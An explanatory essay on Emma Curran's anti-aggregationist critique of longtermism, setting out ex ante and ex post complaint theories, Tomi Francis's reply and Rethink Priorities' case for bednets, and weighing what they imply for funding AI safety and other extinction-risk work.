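# Emma Curran's critique of longtermism and what it implies for prioritizing extinction risks such as AI

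## What is the case for putting extinction risk first, and what does Curran object to?

Longtermism is the view that improving the prospects of people in the very far future should be a leading moral priority. Many of its advocates conclude that reducing the risk of human extinction is one of the best uses of money or of a working life. They reason that humanity could last so long, and include so many people, that even a tiny cut in the risk does more expected good than the best charities working today. Emma Curran, a moral philosopher at Oxford, accepts that calculation but disputes what longtermists infer from it. Each future person gains almost nothing from such a cut, and the total looks enormous only because longtermists add up the gains of an enormous number of people. Philosophers call this aggregation, and many think it is wrong in at least some cases. Curran argues that anyone who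 thinks so should also doubt the usual case for longtermism.

### The expected-value argument

Curran responds to the version of the argument that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They defend an axiological thesis, that effects on the far future matter most to how good our options are, and a deontic thesis, that those effects matter most to what we ought to do. They use "far future" to mean everything more than about a century from now.

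The argument starts with a head count. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives the conservative version. Suppose there is just a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is 0.001 × 10 million × 10 billion, or 100 trillion. That is roughly 12,000 for every person alive today. Greaves and MacAskill also get 100 trillion from a scenario in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, which is the smallest of the six futures they tabulate. (The largest, with digital minds spread across the Milky Way, has 10⁴⁵ lives.)

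The expected number of future people can stay large even if survival is doubtful, because it is an average over all the possibilities, weighted by probability. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. A 1% chance of a much bigger future (a trillion people per century for 100 million years) multiplies it by a hundred.

Next comes a moral premise. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that an event's date has no bearing on its moral importance, so a life in fifty thousand years counts for as much as a life now. Extinction then stands out because it is permanent: whoever prevents it this century affects everything that comes afterwards. Put these together and a minute risk reduction has a very large expected value:

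100 trillion people × a one-in-a-billion risk reduction = 100,000 lives

Whether that beats other ways of helping depends on what the reduction costs. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that spending $250 billion to strengthen healthcare systems against pandemics would cut extinction risk over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million. Thornley reports the result as around 200 million lives per $100, assuming 10²⁴ future people, the number Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate should reach. With only 100 trillion future people, the same spending saves about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly fewer than bednets. Even with that smaller population, a cheaper reduction could do much better than bednets. If $1 billion bought a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing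 an AI catastrophe that would otherwise end humanity, it would save an expected 100 lives per $100, some 4,000 times the bednet figure. So the conservative estimate of 100 trillion supports some extinction-risk projects and not others, and the more sweeping versions of the argument need larger numbers.

Curran objects to the last step of the argument, which moves from what does the most good to what we should do. Longtermists say that if one option is this much better, we have strong and perhaps decisive reason to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that stakes this high create duties even for non-utilitarians.

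### Curran's work on the question

According to Hertford College's page *Dr Emma Curran*, Curran is a Departmental Lecturer in Ethics at Oxford and a member of its Institute for Ethics in AI. She works on normative and practical ethics, especially the ethics of helping, harming and risk. She first published the argument while at Cambridge, in the working paper *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), then reworked it into a journal article, *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025). The article's main example is a donation to AI safety research. A companion chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

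### Why refuse to add people's interests up?

Curran motivates the refusal with a case she calls Late Train. A bystander sees a large driverless train heading for a man who lies unconscious on the track. She can pull a lever that brakes the train, which will make all of its passengers somewhat late, or she can let it kill him. Most people think she must pull the lever, and adding passengers does not change their minds. Yet being late is a small harm, and small harms add up. If the train is big enough, the total harm of the delay exceeds the harm of one death. (Curran asks the reader to suppose that the delay has no worse effects further down the line, such as a surgeon missing an operation.)

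One explanation of the verdict is that no total amount of lateness is worse than a death, so stopping the train always has the better outcome. Curran calls this view axiological anti-aggregationism. She sets it aside, partly because she finds it implausible, though she suspects that much of her argument would carry over to it.

Curran relies on a different explanation, deontic anti-aggregationism. On this view, letting the train run might produce the better outcome, but the bystander still may not do it, because she may not add up thousands of minor grievances to outweigh a man's life. Curran can therefore concede that cutting extinction risk does the most expected good, by any margin. A higher estimate of the future population or its value would not answer her objection. She also argues that doubts about aggregation undermine both any duty to choose long-term projects over rival ones and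 the permissibility of doing so, just as the bystander in Late Train has no permission to let the man die.

An intuition about a train is weak support on its own, and some philosophers, such as Alastair Norcross, accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Curran offers two further reasons. The first is the separateness of persons, which John Rawls and Robert Nozick emphasized. Each late passenger suffers only their own delay, so nobody has a complaint as large as all the delays combined. The second, which Curran takes from Frances Kamm, is that weighing minor inconveniences against a man's life is disrespectful because it fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

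Of the two reasons, the separateness of persons applies more widely. Taken strictly, it counts against every kind of adding-up, including kinds that most people accept, because nobody experiences the sum of ten deaths either. The appeal to respect counts mainly against adding up small benefits to outweigh a life. It is much more insulting to tell a dying man that other people's punctuality counts against saving him than to tell him that other people's lives do.

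### Complaints and when they count

Curran turns these thoughts into a theory using complaints, which some authors call claims. A person has a complaint against an option if it leaves them worse off than another available option would. The more well-being they stand to lose, the stronger the complaint. Two complaints compete when no option satisfies both.

On a fully non-aggregative view, the decision-maker compares competing complaints one against one and never adds them together. This usually means choosing the option whose strongest individual complaint is weakest. The best-known example is contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. Curran singles out two restrictions in the theory. First, people may reject a principle only because of how it affects them personally, so they cannot reject it because total well-being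 would be low. Second, each complaint must be considered on its own, so a hundred people with headaches cannot combine their complaints against one person who is about to die. Contractualists need not be indifferent between saving one life and saving five. Kamm and Scanlon have both tried to show, without adding complaints together, that one should save the larger number when everyone faces the same harm.

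Full non-aggregation gives an awkward result when the harms are close in severity but unequal. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia. Death is the strongest single complaint, so a one-against-one comparison favors saving the one. Many people think the rescuer should help the ten.

Partial aggregation is meant to keep both that judgment and the verdict in Late Train. Its adherents count only relevant complaints, meaning those strong enough compared with the strongest competing complaint, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total, weighted by strength. Suppose a complaint of death has strength 1, quadriplegia 0.5 and lateness one millionth. Ten complaints of quadriplegia total 5, and they outweigh one death because quadriplegia is relevant to death. Ten million complaints of lateness total 10, but lateness is not relevant to death,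 so none of them count and the bystander stops the train.

The outcome then depends almost entirely on when a weaker complaint counts as relevant. In her sketch, Curran says only that it must be sufficiently strong relative to the other complaint. This lack of detail hardly matters when the harms are as different as lateness and death. Relevance is harder to judge when both sides face the same harm with very different probabilities, as is usual when weighing a long-term project against a short-term one.

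### Complaints under risk

We can assess a person's complaint against an option in two ways when the outcome is uncertain. An ex ante assessment is based on how the option changes each particular person's prospects before the outcome is known. An ex post assessment is based on the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever those people turn out to be.

Curran separates the two with a case called Side Effects. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease. Without treatment exactly one of them will die, and nobody can tell which one. A pill would remove the risk for everybody, but it causes nausea. For each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of the disease, though far less bad than actually having it. (Her manuscript prints the individual risk as 0.001%; one in a million is 0.0001%.)

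Ex ante, each of the million people, taken by name, expects to be slightly worse off with the pill than without it, so there are a million small complaints against handing it out and none in favor. Ex post, whoever would die without the pill has a complaint of certain death, and there are a million complaints of nausea on the other side. Compared one against one, the complaint of death is stronger than any complaint of nausea, so everyone should get the pill. Curran thinks each perspective captures something important, since the pill is in nobody's interest as far as anyone can tell beforehand, but somebody will die without it.

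The ex ante and ex post views also differ when the choice is between different people. In a case from Curran's working paper, a doctor has five doses of a medicine. Bernard is already ill and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. The doctor could instead give one dose each to five healthy people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease. Ex ante, Bernard faces near-certain death and each of the others a one-in-five risk, so his complaint is by far the strongest. Ex post, there is one death on each side, so his complaint is no longer the strongest. The ex post view is therefore more promising for anyone who wants to help people who can't yet be identified, including everyone in the far future.

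However, Curran follows Michael Otsuka in discounting ex post complaints more heavily the less an option changes the probability of the harm. For example, a new flight path over an island might save passengers time but create a minuscule risk that a falling plane kills an islander. If the islander's complaint about dying counted at full strength, it would defeat any complaint about longer journeys, and no plane could ever fly over anyone. In Side Effects, no discount applies because the pill reduces the probability of a death from 100% to zero.

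The case is different if each of the million people runs a separate one-in-a-million risk, so that one death is only the average. Curran notes that there are then a million possible complaints of death, with different discounts that follow a binomial distribution. The strongest complaint keeps about 63% of its force, because that is the chance that at least one person dies. The second keeps about 26%, the chance that at least two die, and the third about 8%, the chance that at least three die. All the fractions together add up to one, the expected number of deaths, but a strict non-aggregationist can't add complaints together and must consider only the strongest.

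### What the argument leaves out

In her article, Curran considers only reasons of beneficence, meaning reasons to help others because it does them good. She does not discuss any self-interested reasons people may have to care about the far future.

She also grants future people the same sort of complaints as people alive today, which sets aside the non-identity problem. This problem arises because policies adopted now change who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people living centuries from now under one policy would never have existed under another. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to see how the policy made them worse off. Many complaint-based theorists have assumed that what we owe the far future depends largely on solving this problem. Curran claims that even if it has a solution, future people's complaints are very weak because we can do so little to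 reliably change their prospects.

In the chapter, Curran also holds the size of the future population fixed, which fits extinction risk badly. Most of the 100 trillion people in the longtermist's sum will exist only if humanity survives, whereas complaints in a fixed population come from people who will exist either way and might die early or live badly. Curran acknowledges that a complete contractualist account would have to deal with changing populations. Leaving them out probably helps the longtermist, though, since it is not obvious who could have a complaint if those people are never born.

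## Why would a small cut in AI risk lose to treating ten patients?

Everyone in Curran's main example, Catastrophic Risk, is already alive, so puzzles about who will exist in the future do not affect it. Arthur, a philanthropist, can afford one of two projects. He could pay for a procedure for ten patients who have exhausted every other treatment. All ten will certainly die without it and almost certainly survive with it. Or he could fund AI safety research. The 100 million people of a certain country face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe during their lifetimes, and his donation would cut that risk to five in ten million.

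The donation gives each of them an extra one-in-two-million chance of survival. In expectation, that saves five times as many people as the procedure:

100 million people × 1 in 2 million = 50 lives

Curran argues that Arthur should treat the patients anyway. She reaches this conclusion under all four kinds of anti-aggregative view, which can be fully non-aggregative or partially aggregative, and either ex ante or ex post. She thinks most long-term projects resemble the research because they also barely improve any one person's prospects.

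### Judging by each person's prospects

Ex ante, each patient can complain of facing near-certain death, while each of the 100 million has a complaint about two million times weaker. A fully non-aggregative view compares these complaints one against one, so it clearly favors treating the patients.

On a partially aggregative view, the research could still take priority if the tiny complaints were relevant to the patients' complaints, since they would then add up to 50 deaths against ten. Curran argues that they are not relevant, because nobody will ever experience the sum of 100 million slightly worse prospects, and because counting them would disrespect the patients. She gave the same two reasons against adding up the delays in Late Train.

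Curran's most detailed argument builds on the work of Alex Voorhoeve, who developed the best-known version of partial aggregation. Morality allows people to give their own interests some extra weight, so nobody has to give up their life for a stranger's. But this permission has limits, and it would be wrong for me to let you die to spare myself a sore throat. Voorhoeve uses those limits to explain which claims are relevant when a third party is deciding which of us to help. Since I may not put my sore throat ahead of your life, I also may not raise it as a complaint against helping you.

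Curran turns this into what she calls the sacrifice test. A complaint about a smaller harm is relevant to a complaint about a larger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer the smaller harm when suffering it would spare someone else the larger one.

Curran applies the test to risk with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road, and nobody else is around to help. The child will probably die if Harry does nothing. Visibility on the road is poor, so if he crosses, there is a very small risk that a vehicle will hit and kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If he must, then a tiny risk of death fails the sacrifice test against a large one, and the 100 million complaints are as irrelevant beside the patients' complaints as headaches are beside death. She concedes that some people might judge differently in a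 more abstract case, such as entering a low-risk death lottery to stop someone from choking, but she gives more weight to how people approach risk in everyday situations.

### Why it matters that everyone would die together

The research seems easier to justify on the ex post view, which is based on the harm to whoever would die rather than on each named person's small risk. The donation would reduce the expected number of deaths from AI from 100 to 50. Because these are expected numbers, Arthur isn't necessarily choosing between saving fifty people and saving ten.

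Curran accepts this reasoning for a variant in which each of the 100 million people runs a separate risk, so that the number of deaths will almost certainly be close to the average. Under her discounting rule, the strength of the 75th complaint of death depends on how much the donation changes the chance that at least 75 people die. That many deaths are nearly certain without the donation, when the average is 100, and very unlikely with it, when the average is 50. The 75th complaint therefore keeps over 99% of its strength, and more than twenty complaints keep at least 90% of theirs. Since more complaints of death at nearly full strength support the research than support the procedure, the ex post view can favor the research.

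An AI catastrophe, however, is a dependent risk. In Catastrophic Risk, AI kills either all 100 million people or nobody, never just 50 or 100, and the donation reduces the chance of the first outcome by only one in two million. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million complaints of death by 99.99995%, which leaves each one far weaker than any patient's complaint when they are compared one to one.

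In a comment on an online summary of Curran's working paper, the philosopher Richard Chappell questioned why an ex post complaint should depend on a probability at all. Either 100 million people die or none do, he argued, so why not wait and see who has a complaint? Someone replied that complaints that exist only after the fact can't help anyone decide what to do.

The research would still lose if more lives were at stake. In her chapter on contractualism, Curran imagines 100 million people who share a 0.005% risk that a disease will kill them all, and a single patient who already has it. Removing the shared risk saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But each person's complaint about that risk is discounted to 0.005% of its full force, so the patient's complaint is stronger and treating the patient takes priority.

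A partial aggregationist might want to add up the discounted complaints, which would again total 50 deaths. Curran objects that Arthur would have nothing adequate to say to the patients. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that about 50 other people would have died had he treated them. In the dependent case, he is almost certain that nobody would die as a result of treating them. She adds that it would be wrong to let someone die to avoid a one-in-two-million increase in one's own risk of death, so the discounted complaints also fail the sacrifice test. In her view, expected values matter only insofar as they track what we really expect to happen, and therefore how we can justify our choices.

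Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that she discounts complaints too early. Arthur could instead decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. The 100 million complaints are of death, as are the patients', so at full strength they are plainly relevant. Arthur can then discount them and choose the research, because they add up to 50 against the patients' ten.

Curran replies with the example that motivated discounting, a flight path over an island. If we judge which complaints are relevant before considering the tiny probability of a crash, the passengers' complaints are excluded and the route is forbidden. This is a good objection to ignoring probability in every judgment of relevance, but it doesn't rule out ignoring it in only some of them.

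### Francis's argument that small risks count

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), the philosopher Tomi Francis proposes such a rule. He accepts partial aggregation, so he disagrees with Curran only about how to extend it to risk. In his opening case, 100 Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. You can save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Removing the risk saves 800 lives in expectation. Francis agrees with Curran that the most common ex ante and ex post views favor the Texans, but thinks both are mistaken.

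Francis objects that the ex ante view gives far too much priority to identified people over statistical ones, meaning people who will certainly suffer but whom nobody can yet name. Suppose a lottery will pick exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and you can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk, so the ex ante view implies that you should save Ted. In Francis's more extreme case, a lottery will kill a trillion out of a quintillion people. Each has a one-in-a-million risk, and the ex ante view apparently implies that you should save Ted's left hand rather than the trillion people.

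Johann Frick, who defends an ex ante view of complaints, responds that complaints are only one part of morality and that we also have reasons to make people better off. Francis objects that these reasons need their own theory of partial aggregation, because they must favor saving 800 statistical lives over saving Ted without also implying that we should prevent enough headaches instead of a death. Bastian Steuwer is more willing to accept the ex ante verdict. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), he argues for discounting complaints by objective chances but not by our ignorance. According to Francis, Steuwer thinks it begs the question to describe the choice as one in which 800 people die, since we could equally say that eight million people each run a small risk. Francis answers that both descriptions are true and that the deaths still matter.

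Francis argues against the ex post view by appealing to the separateness of persons. He takes this to imply that the strength and relevance of your complaint can't depend on how many other people have similar complaints. This requirement is weaker than Scanlon's restriction because it lets us add complaints together once each has qualified on its own.

Francis argues that the ex post view breaks even this weaker rule. Imagine a lottery with 100 million tickets, in which the holder of the winning ticket dies. If 99 million people hold one ticket each, there is a 99% chance that someone will die. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. The ex post view treats this like a 99% risk to one known person, so broken fingers are irrelevant and you must stop the lottery. Now suppose only Bill has to play, with a single ticket. You may prevent the broken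 fingers instead, just as we drive people with broken fingers to the hospital even though driving puts pedestrians at some small risk of death. Bill's own risk is the same in both lotteries, yet the broken fingers count against his complaint only when he plays alone.

An ex post theorist can say that the strong complaint in the large lottery belongs to whoever will die. Francis objects that nobody could have this complaint. Bill has only a weak complaint when he plays alone, and it can't become strong merely because others join him. The same is true of every other player, and there is nobody else to have the complaint.

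Other philosophers also disagree about which standard view is worse. Korbinian Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the ex ante view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept and that they should adopt an ex post view. Steuwer (2022), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, argues that nobody has yet given a well-defined ex post version of partial aggregation. Jakob Lohmar, whose Oxford doctoral work is on longtermism and non-consequentialist ethics, rejects both views. He regards statistical lives as an almost decisive objection to the ex ante view and thinks the ex post view is not much better. A 2023 talk in the University of Oxford's DPhil Seminar similarly argued that the standard views conflict with longtermism but that more plausible replacements do not.

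Francis combines his two objections into an argument for saving the New Yorkers. We should save the 800 lottery victims over Ted, so each New Yorker's complaint about a one-in-10,000 risk must be relevant when weighed against a certain death. And a complaint can't lose its relevance because of what happens to other people. So the New Yorkers' complaints are relevant whether exactly 800 of them will die or all eight million will live or die together, and the 800 expected deaths outweigh those of the 100 Texans.

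If this is right, Curran's contrast between dependent and independent risks fails, because each of the 100 million has the same prospects in both versions of her case. Someone who holds the ex ante view can resist this argument by insisting on saving Ted. Curran's ex post theorist can't easily do that, and would have to say that the relevance of one person's complaint depends on whether other people would die at the same time.

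### Three kinds of strength

Francis still has to explain how Bill's small risk can be relevant to certain death and yet too weak to make a broken finger irrelevant. He distinguishes three things that philosophers usually treat as one: how much a complaint adds to the total, how well it can stay relevant against stronger complaints, and how well it can make weaker complaints irrelevant. He discounts the first and third for probability, while the second depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened.

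With certain death set at 1 and lateness at one millionth, the complaints in Curran's cases come out as follows.

| Complaint | Contribution to the total | Ability to stay relevant | Power to exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-in-two-million risk of death | 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Certain lateness | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

In Catastrophic Risk, the 100 million complaints stay relevant because each concerns a death. They total 50 against the patients' ten, so Arthur should fund the research. The view also handles the flight path example. The islander's complaint has too little power to exclude the passengers' complaints, so planes may fly if the time saved is worth the tiny risk.

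Risky Rescue does not refute Francis either. Even if Harry's small risk is relevant to the child's complaint, the child's complaint is vastly stronger, so Harry must still cross the road. His duty to help is therefore no evidence that his complaint is irrelevant. To reach that conclusion, Curran needs the sacrifice test itself, which disqualifies a weak complaint no matter how many people share it.

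A fairer test would put many people in Harry's position. Suppose that saving one child requires ten million people each to run a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. No rescuer could justifiably refuse because of so small a risk, but about ten would die, and it seems wrong to demand that. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, takes it to be part of ordinary morality that one death is better than five million people each bearing a one-in-a-million risk. If so, complaints that fail the sacrifice test can still add up to outweigh a death, which counts against Curran's ex ante argument. Her ex post argument is less vulnerable, because it can count the ten or so rescuers who would die. A challenge to it would need a case in which the rescuers share a single one-in-a-million risk of all dying together, and intuitions about that case are much less clear.

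### What Francis's view costs

Awkwardly, the table also shows that a one-in-two-million risk of death counts against a patient's life while being late does not, even though being late is the larger expected loss. If Arthur could also spare 100 million passengers a delay, preventing the delays would beat the research by 100 to 50, and the research would beat treating the patients by 50 to ten. But treating the patients would beat preventing the delays, because lateness is irrelevant to death, so every option would lose to another. Steuwer has objected that favoring statistical lives leads to such cycles. Francis accepts that it does, but points out that partial aggregation already produces cycles when no risk is involved.

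Joe Horton raises a different objection. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless you intervene, but you could instead prevent a migraine for everyone in Texas. Each Californian's risk is too small to exclude the migraines from consideration, so Francis must say that enough migraines would outweigh the death. Horton finds it bizarre to give a known person's life absolute priority over trivial harms while letting those harms outweigh the life of someone we can't yet identify.

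Francis replies that we already seem to accept this. He uses the industry's share of the world economy to estimate roughly that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that production must stop. The case for stopping would be much stronger if a chemical leak from the factories were certain to kill a few known people with a rare allergy.

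Francis's paper is still a working paper, and there appears to be no published reply. Curran thanks him for comments in her 2025 article but does not discuss his argument. Francis suggests that an opponent who can't accept the migraine verdict could reject the rule that a complaint's relevance is independent of how many people share it. That would let Curran keep her distinction between dependent and independent risks, but she would then need another explanation of why the late passengers can't combine their complaints against the man on the track.

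## What follows for spending on AI safety and other extinction risks?

Few donors will ever choose between ten known patients and an AI safety grant. They more often choose between AI safety and a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author compare these options in *If contractualism, then AMF*, published by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that researches how to do good on a large scale. They thank Curran for her feedback, and conclude that a contractualist should generally prefer bednets to reducing extinction risk, even if reducing the risk does more expected good.

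### The case for bednets

Their argument has three steps. They first make the same point as in Late Train, using Scanlon's example of a technician who is getting painful electric shocks from the equipment broadcasting the World Cup final. Every contractualist they know of would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes to free him, however many people are watching.

The second step extends this to risk, using the ex ante view. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either Amy's risk or the other 200 people's. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation and helping Amy saves half a life, but her claim is fifty times as strong as any of theirs, so the authors think you should probably help her. They allow the number of people to matter when the risks are close. For example, a contractualist could remove a 49% risk from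 each of 1,000 people rather than a 50% risk from one.

Finally, the authors apply this argument to real charities. They argue that bednets noticeably reduce some people's chance of dying, while an extinction-risk project reduces that chance by much less for everyone alive. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for an extinction-causing asteroid strike and 1 in 30 for the largest human-made threat other than AI. They also adopt a common assumption that a project might reduce extinction risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. If that means a ten-thousandth of the 1-in-30 risk, each person's chance of survival rises by 1 in 300,000.

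Future people fare even worse, because any particular one of them will probably never exist. A man produces around two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even one couple has some 700 quadrillion possible combinations. Curran's argument doesn't need this step, since she grants future people the same complaints as anyone else. One could also reply that we owe a justification to future people whoever they turn out to be. Rethink Priorities answers that contractualism is meant to explain why we care about morality, and most people don't care about justifying themselves to people in the far future. That may be true, but it seems a poor reason for owing them less.

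The authors concede that AI could be an exception. If AI is likely enough to kill people who are alive today, and a project can reduce that risk by enough, then even a contractualist should prefer the project to bednets. They doubted that most people saw the risk this way. They also allow that a small chance of sparing someone decades of torture might count for more than a larger chance of saving a life, though they think such outcomes are probably too unlikely to change the ranking.

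### Do bednets pass the same test?

Readers of the post objected that bednets also give each recipient only a small chance of being saved, which one reader put at 0.3% per net. A patient who will certainly die without treatment then has a claim more than 300 times as strong as that of anyone who gets a net. If claims are compared one against one, the patient's claim wins even against 330 million nets, which would save about 990,000 people. Reasoning that ranks bednets above AI safety therefore seems to rank expensive treatment for identified patients above both.

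One possible repair is to treat any risk of death, however small, as relevant to any other, so that the bednet recipients' claims can add up. But that is close to Francis's view that small risks of serious harms count, and it would also bring AI safety research back into consideration.

The ex post version of Curran's argument supports preferring bednets to AI safety more securely than the ex ante version that Fischer and his co-author use. Malaria strikes people separately, so a large distribution of nets will almost certainly prevent many deaths, and each of those deaths generates a complaint at nearly full strength. An AI catastrophe is a dependent risk, so the ex post view doesn't strengthen its potential victims' complaints in this way.

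Even then, whether a donor can expect to save a life depends on the size of the gift. At $4,000 per life saved, a $100 donation has only about a 2.5% chance of saving anyone, and a donor would have to give around $12,000 for a 95% chance. Small donors can say they expect to save a life, but only if they count themselves as part of a larger effort.

Fischer said this objection worried him more than the possibility that contractualism is false. He suggested comparing only the options a donor is seriously considering and asking which the theory favors. If nobody is proposing to fund expensive treatments, the theory can still favor bednets over extinction-risk work. He thinks the ex ante view's trouble with statistical lives is bad but no reason to discard the view, and he would rather consult several flawed theories than trust one.

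He also concluded, more modestly than the post's title suggests, that anyone who gives some credence to views like contractualism probably shouldn't think that 100% of resources should go to extinction risk.

This conclusion depends on how people should act when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Someone with 10% credence in contractualism might give 10% of their budget to the charities it favors. If they always acted on the theory they found most plausible, they would give those charities nothing. If they weighed each theory by both their credence in it and how much is at stake if it is true, trillions of expected future lives could outweigh a 10% credence in contractualism, unless they limited how much one theory's large numbers could count against the others. A small credence in contractualism therefore doesn't establish Fischer's conclusion by itself, though the conclusion is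 natural for people who like to hedge.

### How much can anyone reduce the risk from AI?

In Catastrophic Risk, the initial chance of an AI disaster is only one in a million. Curran considers the objection that many of the risks longtermists worry about are much higher. She replies that the strength of a complaint depends on how much the project reduces the risk, however high the risk was at the start. Reducing it from 10% to 9.99995% would give each person the same 1-in-2-million benefit as Arthur's donation. She attributes these tiny reductions mainly to our inability to control the far future, and a greater danger doesn't make the future easier to control. She allows, however, that if future people are likely to be very badly off, we may have to give their complaints extra weight.

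Current estimates of the risk from AI are far above one in a million. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

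Other experts give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which must be more likely than full extinction. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%.

The disagreement matters even if Curran is right that only the reduction counts, because nobody can reduce a risk by more than its initial size. To protect every living person as much as a bednet that has a 0.3% chance of saving its owner, we would have to remove 3% of a 10% risk of death, or 15% of a 2% risk. If the risk were only 0.08%, even eliminating it wouldn't be enough.

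No ordinary donation could remove 3% of the risk from AI, but a law or an industry-wide change in how companies build it might. If new rules for every developer cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 8%, the chance of survival for everyone alive would rise by 1 in 50. That is more than six times the gain from the bednet and 40,000 times the gain from Arthur's donation.

A patient facing certain death would still have a stronger complaint than any one of these people, so a fully non-aggregative view might favor the patient. Under partial aggregation, the answer depends on whether their complaints are strong enough to be relevant. Curran's sacrifice test excludes tiny risks because nobody may refuse to run one to save a stranger's life, but many people would think it permissible to refuse a 1-in-50 chance of being killed. If the complaints are therefore relevant, those of eight billion people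 add up to 160 million expected deaths. Curran's argument is much less of an obstacle to a legislature choosing such rules than to a donor choosing between charities. A donor could pay to campaign for the rules, but if the gift made them 1 in 100,000 more likely to pass, each person's chance of being saved by it would be only 1 in 5 million.

It is also unclear whether any available rules would work this well. Experts in MIT's late-2025 study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, expected practical safeguards to make AI's harms less severe, but still put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% in several areas, including dangerous capabilities and weapons. They counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a threshold far below extinction. Hubinger added to his warning that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A high estimate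 of the risk leaves room for a large reduction, but some people think the risk is high partly because nobody knows how to reduce it.

### Would Curran let a volcano destroy a city?

Governments routinely spend money on disasters that will probably never happen, and Curran's argument seems to imply that this is wrong too. In a case Curran calls Natural Disaster, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would protect them completely. The same money could instead pay to treat Donald, who lives far away and will otherwise die of an illness. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but this is another dependent risk, so both the ex ante and the ex post views favor treating Donald.

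Curran admits that this conclusion is hard to accept, since governments seem not only permitted but obliged to protect cities. She offers two ways to avoid it, but both work only on the ex post view, and on the ex ante view Donald's claim still takes priority.

Curran's first answer is to judge whole programs of projects. One project probably won't save anybody, but a government that protects many places against many hazards can expect to save lives somewhere. It can justify the program to Donald by pointing to the people it expects to save. She thinks this defense would not work for extinction-risk projects because a program would need an impractical number of them.

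She gives no figures, but if each of *n* independent projects has a probability *p* of saving lives, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one project saves lives | Projects needed for a 50% chance of a success | Projects needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.05%, as with the volcano | 1,386 | 5,990 |
| 5 in 10 million, as with Arthur's donation | 1.4 million | 6 million |

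The contrast between 69 projects and 1.4 million supports Curran's point. However, a government would need to protect nearly 6,000 cities facing such a volcano before it could be 95% confident of saving at least one, so this answer suits floods and other fairly common disasters much better than the volcano case that prompted it.

The calculation also makes AI safety look better than it should, because it treats each project as a separate chance to avert a separate disaster, when many AI projects aim to prevent the same one. Two donations like Arthur's would eliminate the whole one-in-a-million risk in Catastrophic Risk, so a third would add nothing. If the initial risk were 10%, eliminating it would take 200,000 such donations, assuming that later ones worked as well as earlier ones. Even then, there would be only a 10% chance that the donations had saved anyone, because there was a 90% chance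 that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened anyway. That is far short of the near-certainty Curran wants, but it is 200,000 times the chance that Arthur's donation makes the difference, so her verdict on one donation doesn't automatically apply to the whole field.

Curran acknowledges a problem with judging programs by discounted complaints. A disaster program with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth considering, yet a complaint of death discounted by 30% is weaker than Donald's. Contractualists could accept this limitation, or they could adopt partial aggregation and let the discounted complaints add up. If they adopt partial aggregation, they have to say how large a discount is too large, and a 10% chance of saving eight billion people becomes harder to dismiss.

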